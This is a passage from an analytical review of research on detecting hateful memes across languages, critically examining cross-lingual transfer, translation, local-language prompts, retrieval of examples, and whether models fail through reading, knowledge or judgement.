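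Spanish and Italian, on the other hand, share an alphabet and many similar words, such as "musulmanes" and "musulmani" for Muslims. A detector that has learned to associate such words with hate in Spanish could do fairly well in Italian without any knowledge of Italy. The result for this pair is also hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how a detector trained on the three Spanish labels was scored on the two Italian ones.

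*When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026), a larger study of text, avoids some of these problems. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B, an open multilingual model from Meta, on posts in one language at a time and tested each version in 14 languages. They reduced the labels in every dataset to hate and everything else, and most of the datasets define hate in broadly the same way. The table gives macro-F1 from 0 to 100.

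| Trained on | Tested on | Score | Score after training on the test language itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | Hindi | 85 | 85 |
| Urdu | Bengali | 79 | 79 |
| English | French | 78 | 94 |
| English | Spanish | 74 | 90 |
| English | German | 69 | 90 |
| Bengali | French | 51 | 94 |
| Bengali | German | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Spanish | 42 | 90 |
| Chinese | Arabic | 38 | 91 |

The model trained on English lost 16 to 21 points even in three European languages, a large drop, but some of what it learned still helped. The model trained on Chinese learned almost nothing that helped with Arabic. Half of the Arabic test posts are hateful, so a program that gave every post the same answer would score 33.

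By contrast, models trained on Urdu did as well on Hindi and Bengali as models trained on those languages themselves. Hindi and Urdu speakers can understand each other, although the two languages normally use different scripts. A team with no Hindi data may therefore detect hate in Hindi better by training on Urdu data than on an English benchmark. Similarly, an earlier study that Bokaei and colleagues cite found that training on Korean could work better for Chinese than training on English.

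Of the factors that Bokaei and colleagues measured, similarity between the languages best predicted transfer. Overlap in the posts' dates and differences in dataset size were weaker predictors. The researchers hypothesize that shared culture explains some of the remaining variation.

Results for Persian show why transfer between languages is hard to test. Models trained on Arabic or Indonesian did better on Persian posts than the model trained on Persian, but they had about 9,000 training posts each, while the Persian model had only 2,060. This difference could explain the result. Shared culture could too, since all three languages have mostly Muslim speakers, though Persian isn't closely related to the other two.

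Another possible explanation for the European results is that the English, French, Spanish and German posts all come from the same research collection, so similar methods of selecting and labelling them may have made transfer between the languages easier.

### The German memes

Wang and colleagues describe all six of their datasets as native, but the German memes are probably translated English memes from Bui and colleagues. Good transfer between the English and German sets would therefore be weak evidence that a detector can handle German meme culture.

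The German test set was also tiny. The main models' error rates and scores are consistent with a set of 19 memes, 11 hateful and 8 not. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed one hateful meme and wrongly flagged five of the eight others, for a macro-F1 of 0.635. One fewer false alarm would have raised its score to 0.708, so differences of several points between models in German mean very little.

### Does Gemini understand Arabic memes better than English ones?

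Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.756 on the Arabic memes and 0.650 on the English ones. The table compares it with three other general models. The second column shows the approximate score for guessing at random, with each label equally likely.

| Language | Random guessing | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.42 | 0.756 | 0.655 | 0.651 | 0.539 |
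| Bengali | 0.49 | 0.610 | 0.654 | 0.541 | 0.518 |
| English | 0.49 | 0.650 | 0.646 | 0.574 | 0.650 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.635 | 0.513 | 0.367 | 0.316 |
| Italian | 0.50 | 0.676 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.618 |
| Spanish | 0.31 | 0.651 | 0.560 | 0.475 | 0.492 |

The other three models, InstructBLIP and two versions of CogVLM2, mostly scored close to random guessing or below it.

Gemini's best score was on Arabic memes, GPT-4o-mini's and Llama's were on Italian ones, and only Qwen's was on English ones. These results probably reflect differences between the datasets rather than cultural competence, since it would be surprising if models trained on so much English understood Arabic or Italian memes better than English ones.

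Gemini's scores in English and Spanish are almost identical, but the two datasets have different numbers of labels. Guessing gets 0.49 in English and only about 0.31 in Spanish, assuming that Wang and colleagues scored all three Spanish labels. Compared with guessing, then, Gemini did much better in Spanish.

Gemini's errors show another difference:

| Language | Hateful memes missed | Other memes flagged |
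|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 50% | 4% |
| Bengali | 70% | 6% |
| English | 52% | 22% |
| Italian | 54% | 6% |
| Spanish | 30% | 12% |

Gemini missed about half of the hateful memes in both Arabic and English. Its Arabic score is higher because it wrongly flagged far fewer harmless memes. The difference could be because the English benchmark includes benign confounders, which closely resemble hateful memes, and the Arabic dataset has none.

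The share of hateful memes doesn't explain Gemini's advantage in Arabic. At its English error rates, Gemini would score about 0.63 on a test set with the English share of hateful memes, but only 0.58 on one with the Arabic share.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced most of the Arabic labels, though, which may have raised Gemini's Arabic score. If Wang and colleagues drew their test memes from the whole dataset, the score mostly measures how well Gemini matches another American model.

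Gemini missed 70% of the hateful memes in Bengali. The prompt named the task and listed the labels but didn't define hate. A model that counts only attacks on protected groups as hate would miss many of the memes labeled hateful in BHM, so Gemini may have interpreted those memes correctly but applied a different definition of hate.

The error rates are not very reliable. For English memes, the English prompt and the "native-language" prompt should be the same, yet the paper lists different error rates for the two. GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged 45% of the harmless English memes in one entry and 29% in the other. Either the model's answers varied a lot between runs or one of the entries is wrong.

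Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results show how well models match each dataset's local definition of hate rather than a common standard. Comparing models within a language is safer, because they were all tested on the same memes and labels. Qwen equalled Gemini in English but trailed it by 22 points in Arabic, 16 in Spanish and 9 in Bengali. Unlike the raw scores, this pattern is decent evidence that Qwen depends more on English than Gemini does.

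### One model for 38 datasets

A team can also train a model on all the data it has, instead of training on one language and testing on another. Shahroor and colleagues did this with the 38 datasets in their inventory to produce MemeLens, which shares its name with the paper. They started with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open vision-language model, and trained it in two stages, first to label each meme correctly and then to give the label with a short explanation. GPT-4.1 had written the training explanations after being given the correct labels. The team kept the image encoder unchanged throughout, so training could only affect how the model used the encoder's output.

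For comparison, the team trained a separate copy of Qwen3-VL-8B on each dataset. These are the average macro-F1 scores across all 38:

| Model | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| MemeLens | 0.625 |
| Separately trained models | 0.580 |
| GPT-4.1, zero-shot | 0.533 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, zero-shot | 0.482 |

Joint training seems to have helped most where a dataset was too small to learn from alone. About a fifth of the average gain over separate training comes from one English dataset on Islamophobia, which has 515 training memes. A model trained only on that dataset scored 0.34, about the same as giving every meme the same label, while the jointly trained MemeLens scored 0.71.

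The results by language look encouraging at first:

| Language | Datasets | Separately trained | MemeLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Bengali | 4 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 4 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| English | 20 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| German | 1 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Hindi | 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Romanian | 2 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Russian | 1 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Spanish | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

(For separate training in Spanish and Romanian, the paper's own summary by language repeats the scores of an image-only model. The figures here come from its results for individual datasets.)

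MemeLens did worst in English, although most of its training data was in English. But the English average includes tasks such as rating how funny or sarcastic a meme is, on which every trained model scored below 0.3. This is another reason not to rank languages by such scores.

The largest gain was in Spanish, where MemeLens classified about 11 more of the 61 test memes correctly. Those memes come from Multi3Hate, which contains the same memes in several languages. Shahroor and colleagues don't say whether they held back the same memes for testing in every language. If they didn't, the training data may have included the German or Hindi version of a Spanish test meme, usually with the same label.

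Joint training lowered the scores on the only two datasets of native hateful memes outside English, from 0.71 to 0.70 on the Bengali MUTE and from 0.65 to 0.55 on the Arabic Prop2Hate. An older Arabic detector had already reached 0.71 on Prop2Hate. On the English Hateful Memes Challenge, joint training raised the score from 0.74 to 0.78.

The amount of English data could be the reason. Prop2Hate supplied about 1% of the training memes, while MMHS150K, the English Twitter collection, supplied 23%. Two datasets are too few to be sure, but Bokaei and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. Compared with training on each language alone, training one model on all 14 languages lowered the score from 79 to 66 in Bengali and from 80 to 64 in Persian, but raised it from 90 to 95 in Spanish.

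Using equal amounts of data from every language helped only a little. Scores were still 69 in Bengali and 67 in Persian, although the paper's text describes small gains for most of the smaller languages. Training on groups of languages that transferred well to one another worked better, with a score of 83 in both languages.

The paper's figures for each language give an average gain from such groups of about three points, not the 5.6 given in its text. Bokaei and colleagues also chose the groups using the same test results, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. They got similar gains, of 2.4 and 2.1 points, with two versions of Google's Gemma.

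### Training on the English benchmark alone

Shahroor and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the Hateful Memes Challenge alone and tested it on all 38 datasets. The model's macro-F1 was 0.495, well below that of MemeLens. They concluded that models trained on a single benchmark over-specialise and transfer poorly to other tasks and languages.

The experiment is a poor test of transfer between languages. Most of the 38 datasets cover something other than hate, such as sarcasm, metaphor or deepfakes, which the Hateful Memes Challenge doesn't teach a model to recognise. Shahroor and colleagues report only the average across all tasks, so bad results on English sarcasm could hide a good result on Bengali hate. The average is slightly higher than the 0.482 that Qwen3-VL-8B scored without any training, so training on the English benchmark doesn't seem to have damaged the model overall, even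 if it helped very little.

The Arabic AHA-Memes dataset would allow a fairer test, because its definition of hate is almost the same as the English benchmark's. Researchers could fine-tune a model on the English memes, test it on the Arabic ones, and compare its recall and false alarms with those of the same model before fine-tuning and after fine-tuning on Arabic memes. They could also include MemeLens, since the Qatar Computing Research Institute's model card, *MemeLens VLM*, provides code for running it.

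## Do translation, local-language prompts or local examples help?

Many countries don't have the thousands of labelled memes that fine-tuning usually takes, so researchers have looked for methods that need fewer. A team can translate captions into English, write the model's instructions in the local language, or put a few labelled local memes into the prompt. There is reasonably good evidence only for local examples, and they reduce the number of labels needed by less than one might expect.

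### Translating the caption

Wang and colleagues report that every general model they tested did better with a meme's original caption than with a translated one. They were testing translate-then-detect, which is attractive because a platform could use one English detector everywhere. They used Google Translate to translate the captions from their six datasets into each of the other five languages, then gave the models each translated caption with the original picture.

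Their main example is an Arabic meme about a couple's quarrel. The caption sets the scene ("when, in the middle of the fight, he tells you") and then gives the man's complaint, which is roughly "You made me hate girls". Arabic speakers take this as harmless exaggeration, much like telling someone that they have put you off dating. Wang and colleagues explain the failure in three steps:

1. Google Translate renders the complaint literally, with the English verb "hate", which is stronger than the Arabic verb is in this context.
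2. The English caption now has "hate" next to a protected group, women.
3. The model's safety training has taught it to treat that combination as hate speech, so it flags the meme.

The third step is a guess about the model's inner workings. The paper doesn't report testing it, for example by changing the translation to "You've put me off girls" and checking whether the model still flags the meme. The literal translation isn't bad, since most English speakers who read the whole caption would recognise a lovers' quarrel. The model may instead be bad at recognising exaggeration in English.

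Translation can also hide hate. According to Wang and colleagues, Bengali captions often lose their sarcasm in English and become harmless statements, and Arabic dialect expressions and political allusions turn into neutral phrases.

To measure how much the translations lost, two native speakers per language pair rated 50 captions on a four-level scale, with 4 as the best score:

| Translation into English from | Correct language | Preserved meaning |
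|---|---|---|
| German | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Arabic | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Italian | 3.22 | 3.11 |
| Bengali | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Spanish | 2.89 | 2.89 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the translations were mostly correct but preserved meaning less reliably. The ratings don't support this distinction, since the two columns are identical except for Italian. The ratings may also cover very few captions. Nine ratings would give averages of 3.22, 3.11 and 2.89 (29/9, 28/9 and 26/9), while 100 ratings would be unlikely to produce all three. The perfect German score is unsurprising because the German memes were probably themselves translated from English.

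Arabic is the most puzzling case because models did worse with the translations, even though these scored nearly full marks. If that is right, meaning lost in translation may not be the main reason for the drop.

Another possible reason is the design of the test. Wang and colleagues translated only the typed caption and left the picture unchanged, including the text inside it, so a model received an Arabic caption in the picture and an English one next to it. If the mismatch confused the model, the test exaggerates the harm that translation does. But the test could also understate the harm, because a model that reads Arabic well could have recovered the lost meaning from the picture. In a full translate-then-detect system, the classifier might get only the English text. Wang and colleagues left the text in the images alone because extracting and replacing it introduces errors of its own.

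Bui and colleagues translated whole memes from English into other languages, so their collection can't show what a Bengali or Arabic meme loses when translated into English.

Other evidence is mixed. *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?* (2025), a study of text in eight languages, cites earlier work in which translating posts into English helped. The winners of the South Asian competition HASOC-Meme gained little from adding a translation and a picture description to the original caption. Adding a translation is safer than replacing the caption with one, because the detector can still use any slur, pun or dialect word that the translation drops.

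### Writing the prompt in the local language

Wang and colleagues also conclude that prompts in the local language significantly improve detection. Their own scores don't support this. The table gives each model's average macro-F1 over the six languages, first without examples and then with one example per label:

| Model | English prompt | Local prompt | English prompt, one-shot | Local prompt, one-shot |
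|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | 0.657 | 0.656 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.574 | 0.549 | 0.652 | 0.613 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | 0.520 | 0.557 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese version) | 0.482 | 0.287 | 0.435 | 0.528 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | 0.583 | 0.593 |

Without examples, local-language prompts lowered the average for four of the six models and clearly helped only InstructBLIP, the weakest. Gemini's average rose slightly, but only because of the tiny German test set. Without German, local-language prompts lowered it from 0.669 to 0.664.

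The results for individual languages are no more favourable to local-language prompts. Excluding English, where the two prompts are the same, the local prompt did better in 11 of 30 zero-shot comparisons. With examples, it did better in 18 of 30, which is close to what we'd expect if the language of the prompt made no difference.

Most of GPT-4o-mini's drop comes from Arabic, where its score fell from 0.655 to 0.316. It flagged 57% of the harmless Arabic memes with an Arabic prompt, up from 22% with an English one. Wang and colleagues think the Arabic prompt made the model react to single slang or aggressive words, even in sarcastic or harmless memes, while the English prompt led it to consider the context. They acknowledge in their discussion that local prompts hurt this model, which is hard to reconcile with their general conclusion.

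With local prompts, the Chinese and English versions of CogVLM2 got exactly the same scores in Arabic, Bengali, German and Italian. The Bengali (0.273) and Italian (0.342) scores are about what a program would get by calling every meme hateful. The models probably couldn't follow the instructions in these languages at all, although the error rates in the paper don't fit this explanation.

The favourable conclusion may come from comparing an English prompt without examples to a local-language prompt with examples. All six models did better with the second prompt, but it both changed the language and added examples. GPT-4o-mini and Llama did at least as well when they got the examples with an English prompt.

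Other studies also give little reason to translate the prompt. Bui and colleagues found no significant gain from local-language prompts on Multi3Hate. In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared English and Arabic prompts for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and four models built for Arabic. The models classified YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic, which native speakers of each dialect had labelled as sexist or not. When the prompt asked for a yes or no, English prompts scored higher in 34 of 40 comparisons. The prompt language made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra, which had an average macro-F1 of 0.774 in both languages without examples. All four Arabic models did better with English prompts. ALLaM, for example, scored 0.594 with an English prompt and 0.559 with an Arabic one.

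The result comes from text comments about one kind of prejudice, so it may not hold for memes. It also depended on the question. When Bazaid and Zubiaga asked models to estimate how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist, the Arabic models were mostly closer to the actual number with Arabic prompts. For a yes-or-no decision, English instructions seem at least as good, since models have probably been trained much more on following them.

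The language in which a model gives its reasons doesn't matter much either. Kmainasi and colleagues asked three commercial models to explain their reasoning before labelling the Arabic memes, once in English and once in Arabic. These were the macro-F1 scores:

| Model | No reasons | Reasons in English | Reasons in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.711 | 0.709 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5 | 0.628 | 0.642 | 0.647 |
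| Gemini Flash | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.493 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's gain from reasoning in Arabic equals catching about nine more of the 337 hateful test memes with the same number of false alarms. Kmainasi and colleagues suggest that writing in Arabic can cause more errors in weaker models, but Gemini Flash's score fell by only 0.006, too little to support that. When they asked for the type of attack instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with reasons in English (0.358, versus 0.333 in Arabic).

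### Naming the country, or giving the definition

Bui and colleagues named the country in the prompt to get models to apply that country's standards instead of American ones, but accuracy generally fell. Lee and colleagues had earlier seen a similar small drop when they asked GPT-4 about hate speech in Singapore.

The failure makes some sense, because the word "Germany" in a prompt gives the model no information about what happened in Cologne on New Year's Eve 2015. The word can help only if the model already has that information and has failed to use it, or has learned how Germans tend to judge such jokes. Without either, the model may rely on a stereotype of the country.

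Telling the model what the annotators were looking for worked better. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra either a definition of sexism that covered contempt for anyone because of their gender or the one their annotators had used, which covers only sexism against women. Switching to the annotators' definition, which requires no labelled examples, raised macro-F1 from 0.747 to 0.776 on comments from all three dialects and cut false alarms by 13%, while recall stayed about the same. Adding 24 labelled examples raised macro-F1 by a similar amount, to 0.799.

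False alarms fell by about a quarter on the comments in Moroccan dialect but not at all on those in Saudi dialect. Even with the right definition, the model flagged too many comments, including religious advice about modest dress that the annotators did not consider sexist.

### One example per label

Wang and colleagues asked two native speakers of each language, both familiar with its memes, to pick one typical hateful meme and one typical harmless one. The researchers put these into the prompt, each with its correct label and a short reason, and used the same examples for every model.

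With English prompts, adding examples helped the weakest model, InstructBLIP, the most. Its average rose from 0.314 to 0.583, still well below the 0.663 that Gemini scored without examples. Gemini's average rose only to 0.665. Llama gained eight points on average, but about three quarters of that came from the German test set.

The examples probably helped mostly by showing the models what kind of answer to give and roughly how the dataset separates hateful memes from harmless ones. Wang and colleagues call the examples a cultural intervention, but if they worked by supplying missing cultural knowledge, they should have helped least on English memes. InstructBLIP gained 22 points on English memes. GPT-4o-mini gained 8 and Llama 10, about as much as each gained on Arabic memes. One or two memes are also unlikely to teach a model much about a subject like Bengali politics.

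Examples can also lower scores, as they did in Italian for Gemini, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Qwen when the prompt was in English. The scores and error rates of the first three are consistent with a test set of 100 memes, 52 of them hateful. On that basis, Gemini caught 24 of the hateful memes without examples and 16 with them, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 34 to 24 and Llama from 29 to 19. Perhaps the hateful Italian example was so blatant that milder memes looked harmless by comparison. Wang and colleagues used only one set of examples per language and acknowledge that other sets might give different results.

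### Retrieving similar examples

Instead of using the same examples every time, a system can look for labelled memes that resemble the new one. Kmainasi and colleagues tested this on their Arabic memes with Qwen3-VL-8B:

1. A program called jina-clip-v2 turns the picture and the text of every meme into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures or texts get similar numbers.
2. For each new meme, the system ranks the 3,500 labelled training memes twice, once by how similar their text is and once by how similar their picture is.
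3. It combines the two rankings into one score for each training meme.
4. It puts the memes with the highest scores into the prompt, each with its picture, text and correct label, and then asks about the new meme.

The third step uses a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

score = 1 / (60 + rank by text) + 1 / (60 + rank by picture)

A training meme that comes 10th in both rankings gets 1/70 + 1/70, or about 0.029. One that comes first by text but 200th by picture gets 1/61 + 1/260, or about 0.020. Memes that are fairly similar in both respects therefore score higher than those that match in only one. The formula uses only ranks, so the program's similarity values for text and pictures can be on different scales.

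Without any examples, the model had a macro-F1 of 0.643. With examples, it scored:

| How the system chose the examples | 1 example | 3 examples | 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.547 | 0.637 | 0.648 |
| Similar text | 0.579 | 0.659 | 0.688 |
| Similar picture | 0.577 | 0.648 | 0.690 |
| Both combined | 0.574 | 0.669 | 0.708 |

Giving the model one example made it perform worse, however the system chose the example. A single example shows only one of the two labels, so the model may have leaned too much towards that label. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem because their one-shot prompts contained an example of each label.

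Five random examples barely helped, while five similar ones raised the score by more than six points. Judging by the accuracy and recall figures, the model caught 153 of the 337 hateful memes instead of 107, and wrongly flagged 45 of the others instead of 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost exactly the same on these memes without examples. A smaller version of Qwen did best with three examples and slightly worse with five.

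Similar memes may help more when a system takes a vote over their labels than when it puts them in the prompt. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (2025) cites earlier evidence that examples in the prompt help less with memes than with other tasks. Its own system uses a vote over the labels of retrieved memes, which made better use of the examples. The Bengali system by Tanvir and Alam also relies partly on such a vote.

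Bazaid and Zubiaga provide more evidence that examples help, though again only for text. Examples raised macro-F1 in 35 of 40 comparisons when the prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer. With English prompts, eight examples raised ALLaM's average from 0.594 to 0.668 but GPT-5.6 Terra's only from 0.774 to 0.785. The strongest model gained little, as Gemini did in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### The cost in local labels

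Of these remedies, retrieval has the best evidence for memes, although that evidence comes from one dataset and two sizes of the same model. It doesn't save many labels, because the system chose the five examples in each prompt from 3,500 labelled memes, and five random examples made almost no difference. Kmainasi and colleagues did not test a smaller pool, so their results don't show whether 500 labelled memes would have been enough.

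Fine-tuning the same model on the same 3,500 memes gave a macro-F1 of 0.768, six points more than retrieval. The fine-tuned model caught 221 hateful memes, compared with 153 for retrieval, but it also raised 87 false alarms instead of 45. Fine-tuning is usually the better choice for a team that has the labels and can train a model. Retrieval makes more sense with a commercial model that the team can't train, or when new jokes appear faster than the team can retrain. The team can add a newly labelled meme to the pool and use it the same day.

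Labels for the Arabic dataset AHA-Memes cost about 80 cents per meme, so 3,500 would cost roughly $2,800. Fine-tuning may need far fewer. In *Can Prompting LLMs Unlock Hate Speech Detection across Languages?*, fine-tuned text models overtook few-shot prompting after 100 to 200 labelled posts in Spanish, 300 to 400 in Hindi and 600 to 700 in German. At 80 cents each, 700 labels would cost $560. Memes will probably need more labels than text, because a detector also has to learn how pictures change the meaning of captions. Finding enough hateful memes to label, and annotators who understand them, could well cost more than the labelling.

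## Do models fail to see, to know or to judge?

When a detector labels a hateful meme "not hateful", the label doesn't show what went wrong. The model may have misread the caption or the picture, read both correctly without knowing what they refer to, or worked out the attack but classed it as a joke. These failures need different remedies. Labelled examples can change a model's verdicts, for instance, but they won't teach it to read Bengali letters.

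For memes in widely used scripts, the evidence suggests that models fail mostly because they lack knowledge or judge poorly. However, the best studies of knowledge use harmless memes, and the evidence on judgement is limited.

### Can the models read the captions?

Bui and colleagues tested models on Multi3Hate in two ways. In one test, the model got only the meme and had to read the caption from the picture. In the other, the prompt also contained the caption as typed text, which should make little difference to a model that reads well. The typed captions improved results in every language except English, which suggests that the models were worse at reading the other languages. The table shows how often four models matched the American labels on the Hindi memes:

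| Model | Picture only | Picture and typed caption |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2 76B | 48.4% | 59.1% |
| LLaVA OneVision 73B | 58.2% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61.4% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7% | 71.3% |

InternVL2 seems to have got almost nothing from the Hindi captions by itself. Without typed captions, it matched 48% of the American labels, 42% of the German, 46% of the Mexican, 43% of the Indian and 41% of the Chinese. A program that called every meme harmless would have matched 49%, 41%, 45%, 40% and 37% respectively. So InternVL2 probably flagged very few memes, perhaps because it couldn't read the text on them. Someone who saw only its verdicts might have thought it was too cautious about calling memes hateful.

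Unfamiliar letters can't be the whole explanation. Typed captions also raised InternVL2's score by five points in English and six in German. They raised LLaVA OneVision's German score by nearly five points but lowered its English score by three, even though the two languages use almost the same alphabet. Perhaps LLaVA OneVision was trained on too little German to read the words reliably, or the typed text made it rely more on the caption.

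Typed captions gave two of the five models little help with Hindi. With captions, GPT-4o agreed slightly more with the American labels but slightly less with the Indian ones (63.9%, down from 65.4% without captions), and its average over the five countries barely changed. Qwen2-VL 72B's agreement with the German, Mexican and Chinese labels changed by at most 0.2 points.

Newer tests show that how well models read text still depends heavily on the script. *GlotOCR Bench* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to transcribe short texts in 158 scripts and counted how often they got at most 5% of the characters wrong. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, met this standard for 95% of the texts in Latin script and 83% in a group of nine scripts that includes Arabic, Chinese and Devanagari. Across the other 148 scripts, it averaged 8%. That last group includes Bengali but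 also ancient scripts such as Linear B, so the average is weak evidence of how well the model reads Bengali.

A model that can't read a script often gives no indication of the failure. Kargaran and colleagues found that models tended to produce fluent text in a script they could read, for example Devanagari when the image contained Gujarati. A detector that works from such a transcript would classify text that isn't in the meme.

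Reading ability also varies by model and material. *IndicVisionBench* (Faraz, Akash and colleagues, 2025) tested models on scanned book pages in ten Indian languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in all ten, while GPT-4o did badly, even though it had coped with the Hindi memes. A page with hundreds of words is much harder to read than a meme, but the result is a reason to test whether a model can read a script before blaming its mistakes on culture.

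### What MemeBench checks

*MemeBench* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 models explain memes that depend on outside knowledge. The test used 768 Chinese memes from the video platform Bilibili and 485 English ones from Reddit and ImgFlip. About half of the memes are about anime, comics or games.

One Chinese meme shows a man in an ancient official's hat and a modern suit, holding an Oscar. The caption reads "Zhuge Liang after returning from Zhou Yu's funeral". MemeBench checks an explanation of such a meme in four respects:

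- Visible content: it describes the hat, the suit and the statuette, and gives the caption.
- Identity: it names Zhuge Liang, a strategist in the classic novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, and the Oscar.
- Background knowledge: it mentions that Zhuge Liang wept at the funeral of his rival Zhou Yu, and that many people consider the tears fake.
- Reasoning: it explains the joke, which is that he deserves an award for his acting.

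One model described the official and the statuette correctly but did not recognize the story behind them, and interpreted the meme as being about political scheming.

Each meme's checklist has about 12 items, and an explanation counts as complete only if it covers all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.1 marked the explanations, and an item counted only if both models accepted it. On a sample of 150 answers, their combined verdicts agreed with human ones almost as well as two people agreed with each other (kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.84). Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the models under test. It came first, and would have done so with GPT-5.1 as the only judge.

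These are its results by language:

| What the explanation covers | English | Chinese | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible content | 95.3% | 90.4% | 4.9 |
| Identity | 87.0% | 66.8% | 20.2 |
| Background knowledge | 83.3% | 61.1% | 22.2 |
| Reasoning | 91.1% | 67.6% | 23.5 |
| All four | 76.7% | 49.9% | 26.8 |

Gemini described the Chinese memes nearly as well as the English ones but was much worse at recognising who was in them and what they alluded to. Its reasoning about them was also worse, probably as a result. For a typical model, only about 2% of answers had the right people or characters and the right background but missed the joke. Another 13% had the right people or characters but lacked the background.

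Two bilingual people who knew meme culture well also explained 150 of the memes. Their explanations were complete 83% of the time, compared with 60% for Gemini on the whole collection. They scored five points higher than Gemini on visible content and about 20 points higher on each of identity and knowledge.

### Is Chinese harder, or are the Chinese memes harder?

Chinese-made models also did better on the English memes. Kimi-K2.5, from the Beijing company Moonshot, fully explained 47% of the English memes and 32% of the Chinese ones. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus fully explained 33% and 26%, respectively. Of the 26 models, 24 did better in English, and the other two explained about 1% of the memes in either language.

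The two sets of memes aren't equivalent, though. They come from different platforms, and 59% of the Chinese memes are about anime, comics or games, compared with 36% of the English ones. Models find those subjects hard in both languages. MemeBench gives separate scores for them, from which one can calculate the scores for all the other memes. The table shows the share of memes that each model explained fully:

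| Model | Anime, comics and games: English | Anime, comics and games: Chinese | Other subjects: English | Other subjects: Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 47% | 83% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 37% | 30% | 63% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 19% | 64% | 42% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 32% | 26% | 55% | 41% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20% | 17% | 46% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 21% | 18% | 40% | 37% |

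The mix of subjects explains more than half of Qwen's gap, which shrinks from 7.5 points to about three within each group of subjects. It explains little of Gemini's gap, which is wider on subjects such as films, daily life and public life than it is overall.

Where a model was made seems to matter. GPT-5.6-Terra and Qwen3.6-Plus have almost the same overall score, but outside anime, comics and games, Terra's gap is 16 points and Qwen's is 3. On these other subjects, Qwen explained as many Chinese memes as the much stronger GPT-5.6-Sol. One likely reason is that Chinese developers train their models on more material about everyday Chinese life.

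That doesn't explain why even Chinese models did better in English. The English memes may be easier. The human score covers both languages together, so it doesn't show whether people also found the Chinese memes harder.

MemeBench is also limited because Wang, Tu and colleagues excluded explicitly hateful memes. A model that can't identify Zhuge Liang would probably also miss many references in hateful Chinese memes, but the benchmark doesn't test this. Models also don't have to judge whether a meme is hateful, so the "reasoning" check covers only whether they understand the joke.

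### What a short note can fix

If models lack background knowledge, giving it to them should help. Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MemeCULT-1K* with 1,000 Bengali, Hindi and English memes from South Asia, again without hateful ones. Models explained each meme twice, once from the image alone and once with a short note on its cultural context. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score for nine models rose from 2.57 to 3.43 with the note. The small GPT-5 Nano rose from 1.98 to 3.64 on Bengali memes. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash had less room to improve and rose from 3.84 to 4.31.

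The notes came from people who had already understood the memes, so they may have given away part of the joke as well as the background. Even so, they left many explanations wrong. Dipto and colleagues sorted the errors of two models by cause and checked which ones the notes had resolved:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors due to missing cultural knowledge | 16–26% | 34–63% |
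| Errors due to misidentifying a person or reference | 23–41% | 7–12% |
| Errors due to misperceiving the picture | 1–2% | 1–2% |
| Knowledge errors that the note resolved | 13–33% | 9–22% |

(The ranges cover the three languages.)

The errors fit the pattern in MemeBench. Neither model often misperceived the picture. Gemini, the stronger model, picked the wrong person or reference more often than it lacked the background knowledge, except in Bengali, where missing knowledge was slightly more common. Most of Gemma's errors came from missing background knowledge.

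In every language, though, the note resolved at most a third of the errors that Dipto and colleagues had attributed to missing knowledge. A better explanation can still be wrong, and a sentence of background may not be enough if the subject was absent from the model's training data. Dipto and colleagues report that errors about wordplay and dialect were especially hard to fix with notes. That was true of Gemma, but in English and Bengali the notes resolved a larger share of Gemini's language errors than of its knowledge errors.

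### Searching by name

On a platform, nobody has written a note for a new meme, so a system has to find the background itself. Wang, Tu and colleagues built one called KAR, which works in four steps:

1. The model extracts the text from the meme, describes the main visual clue in a few words, guesses which people, characters or works appear, and suggests web searches. It rates its confidence in each guess.
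2. The system compares the text, the clue and the more confident guesses with CultureBase, a collection of about 5,000 cultural entries from a Chinese anime encyclopedia and the English site Know Your Meme. It keeps up to five entries that are similar enough.
3. It turns each of these into a search for the name, the work it comes from and the words "meme origin", and adds the model's own suggestions. It then runs at most five searches.
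4. The model receives the meme again, along with the search results, and writes its explanation.

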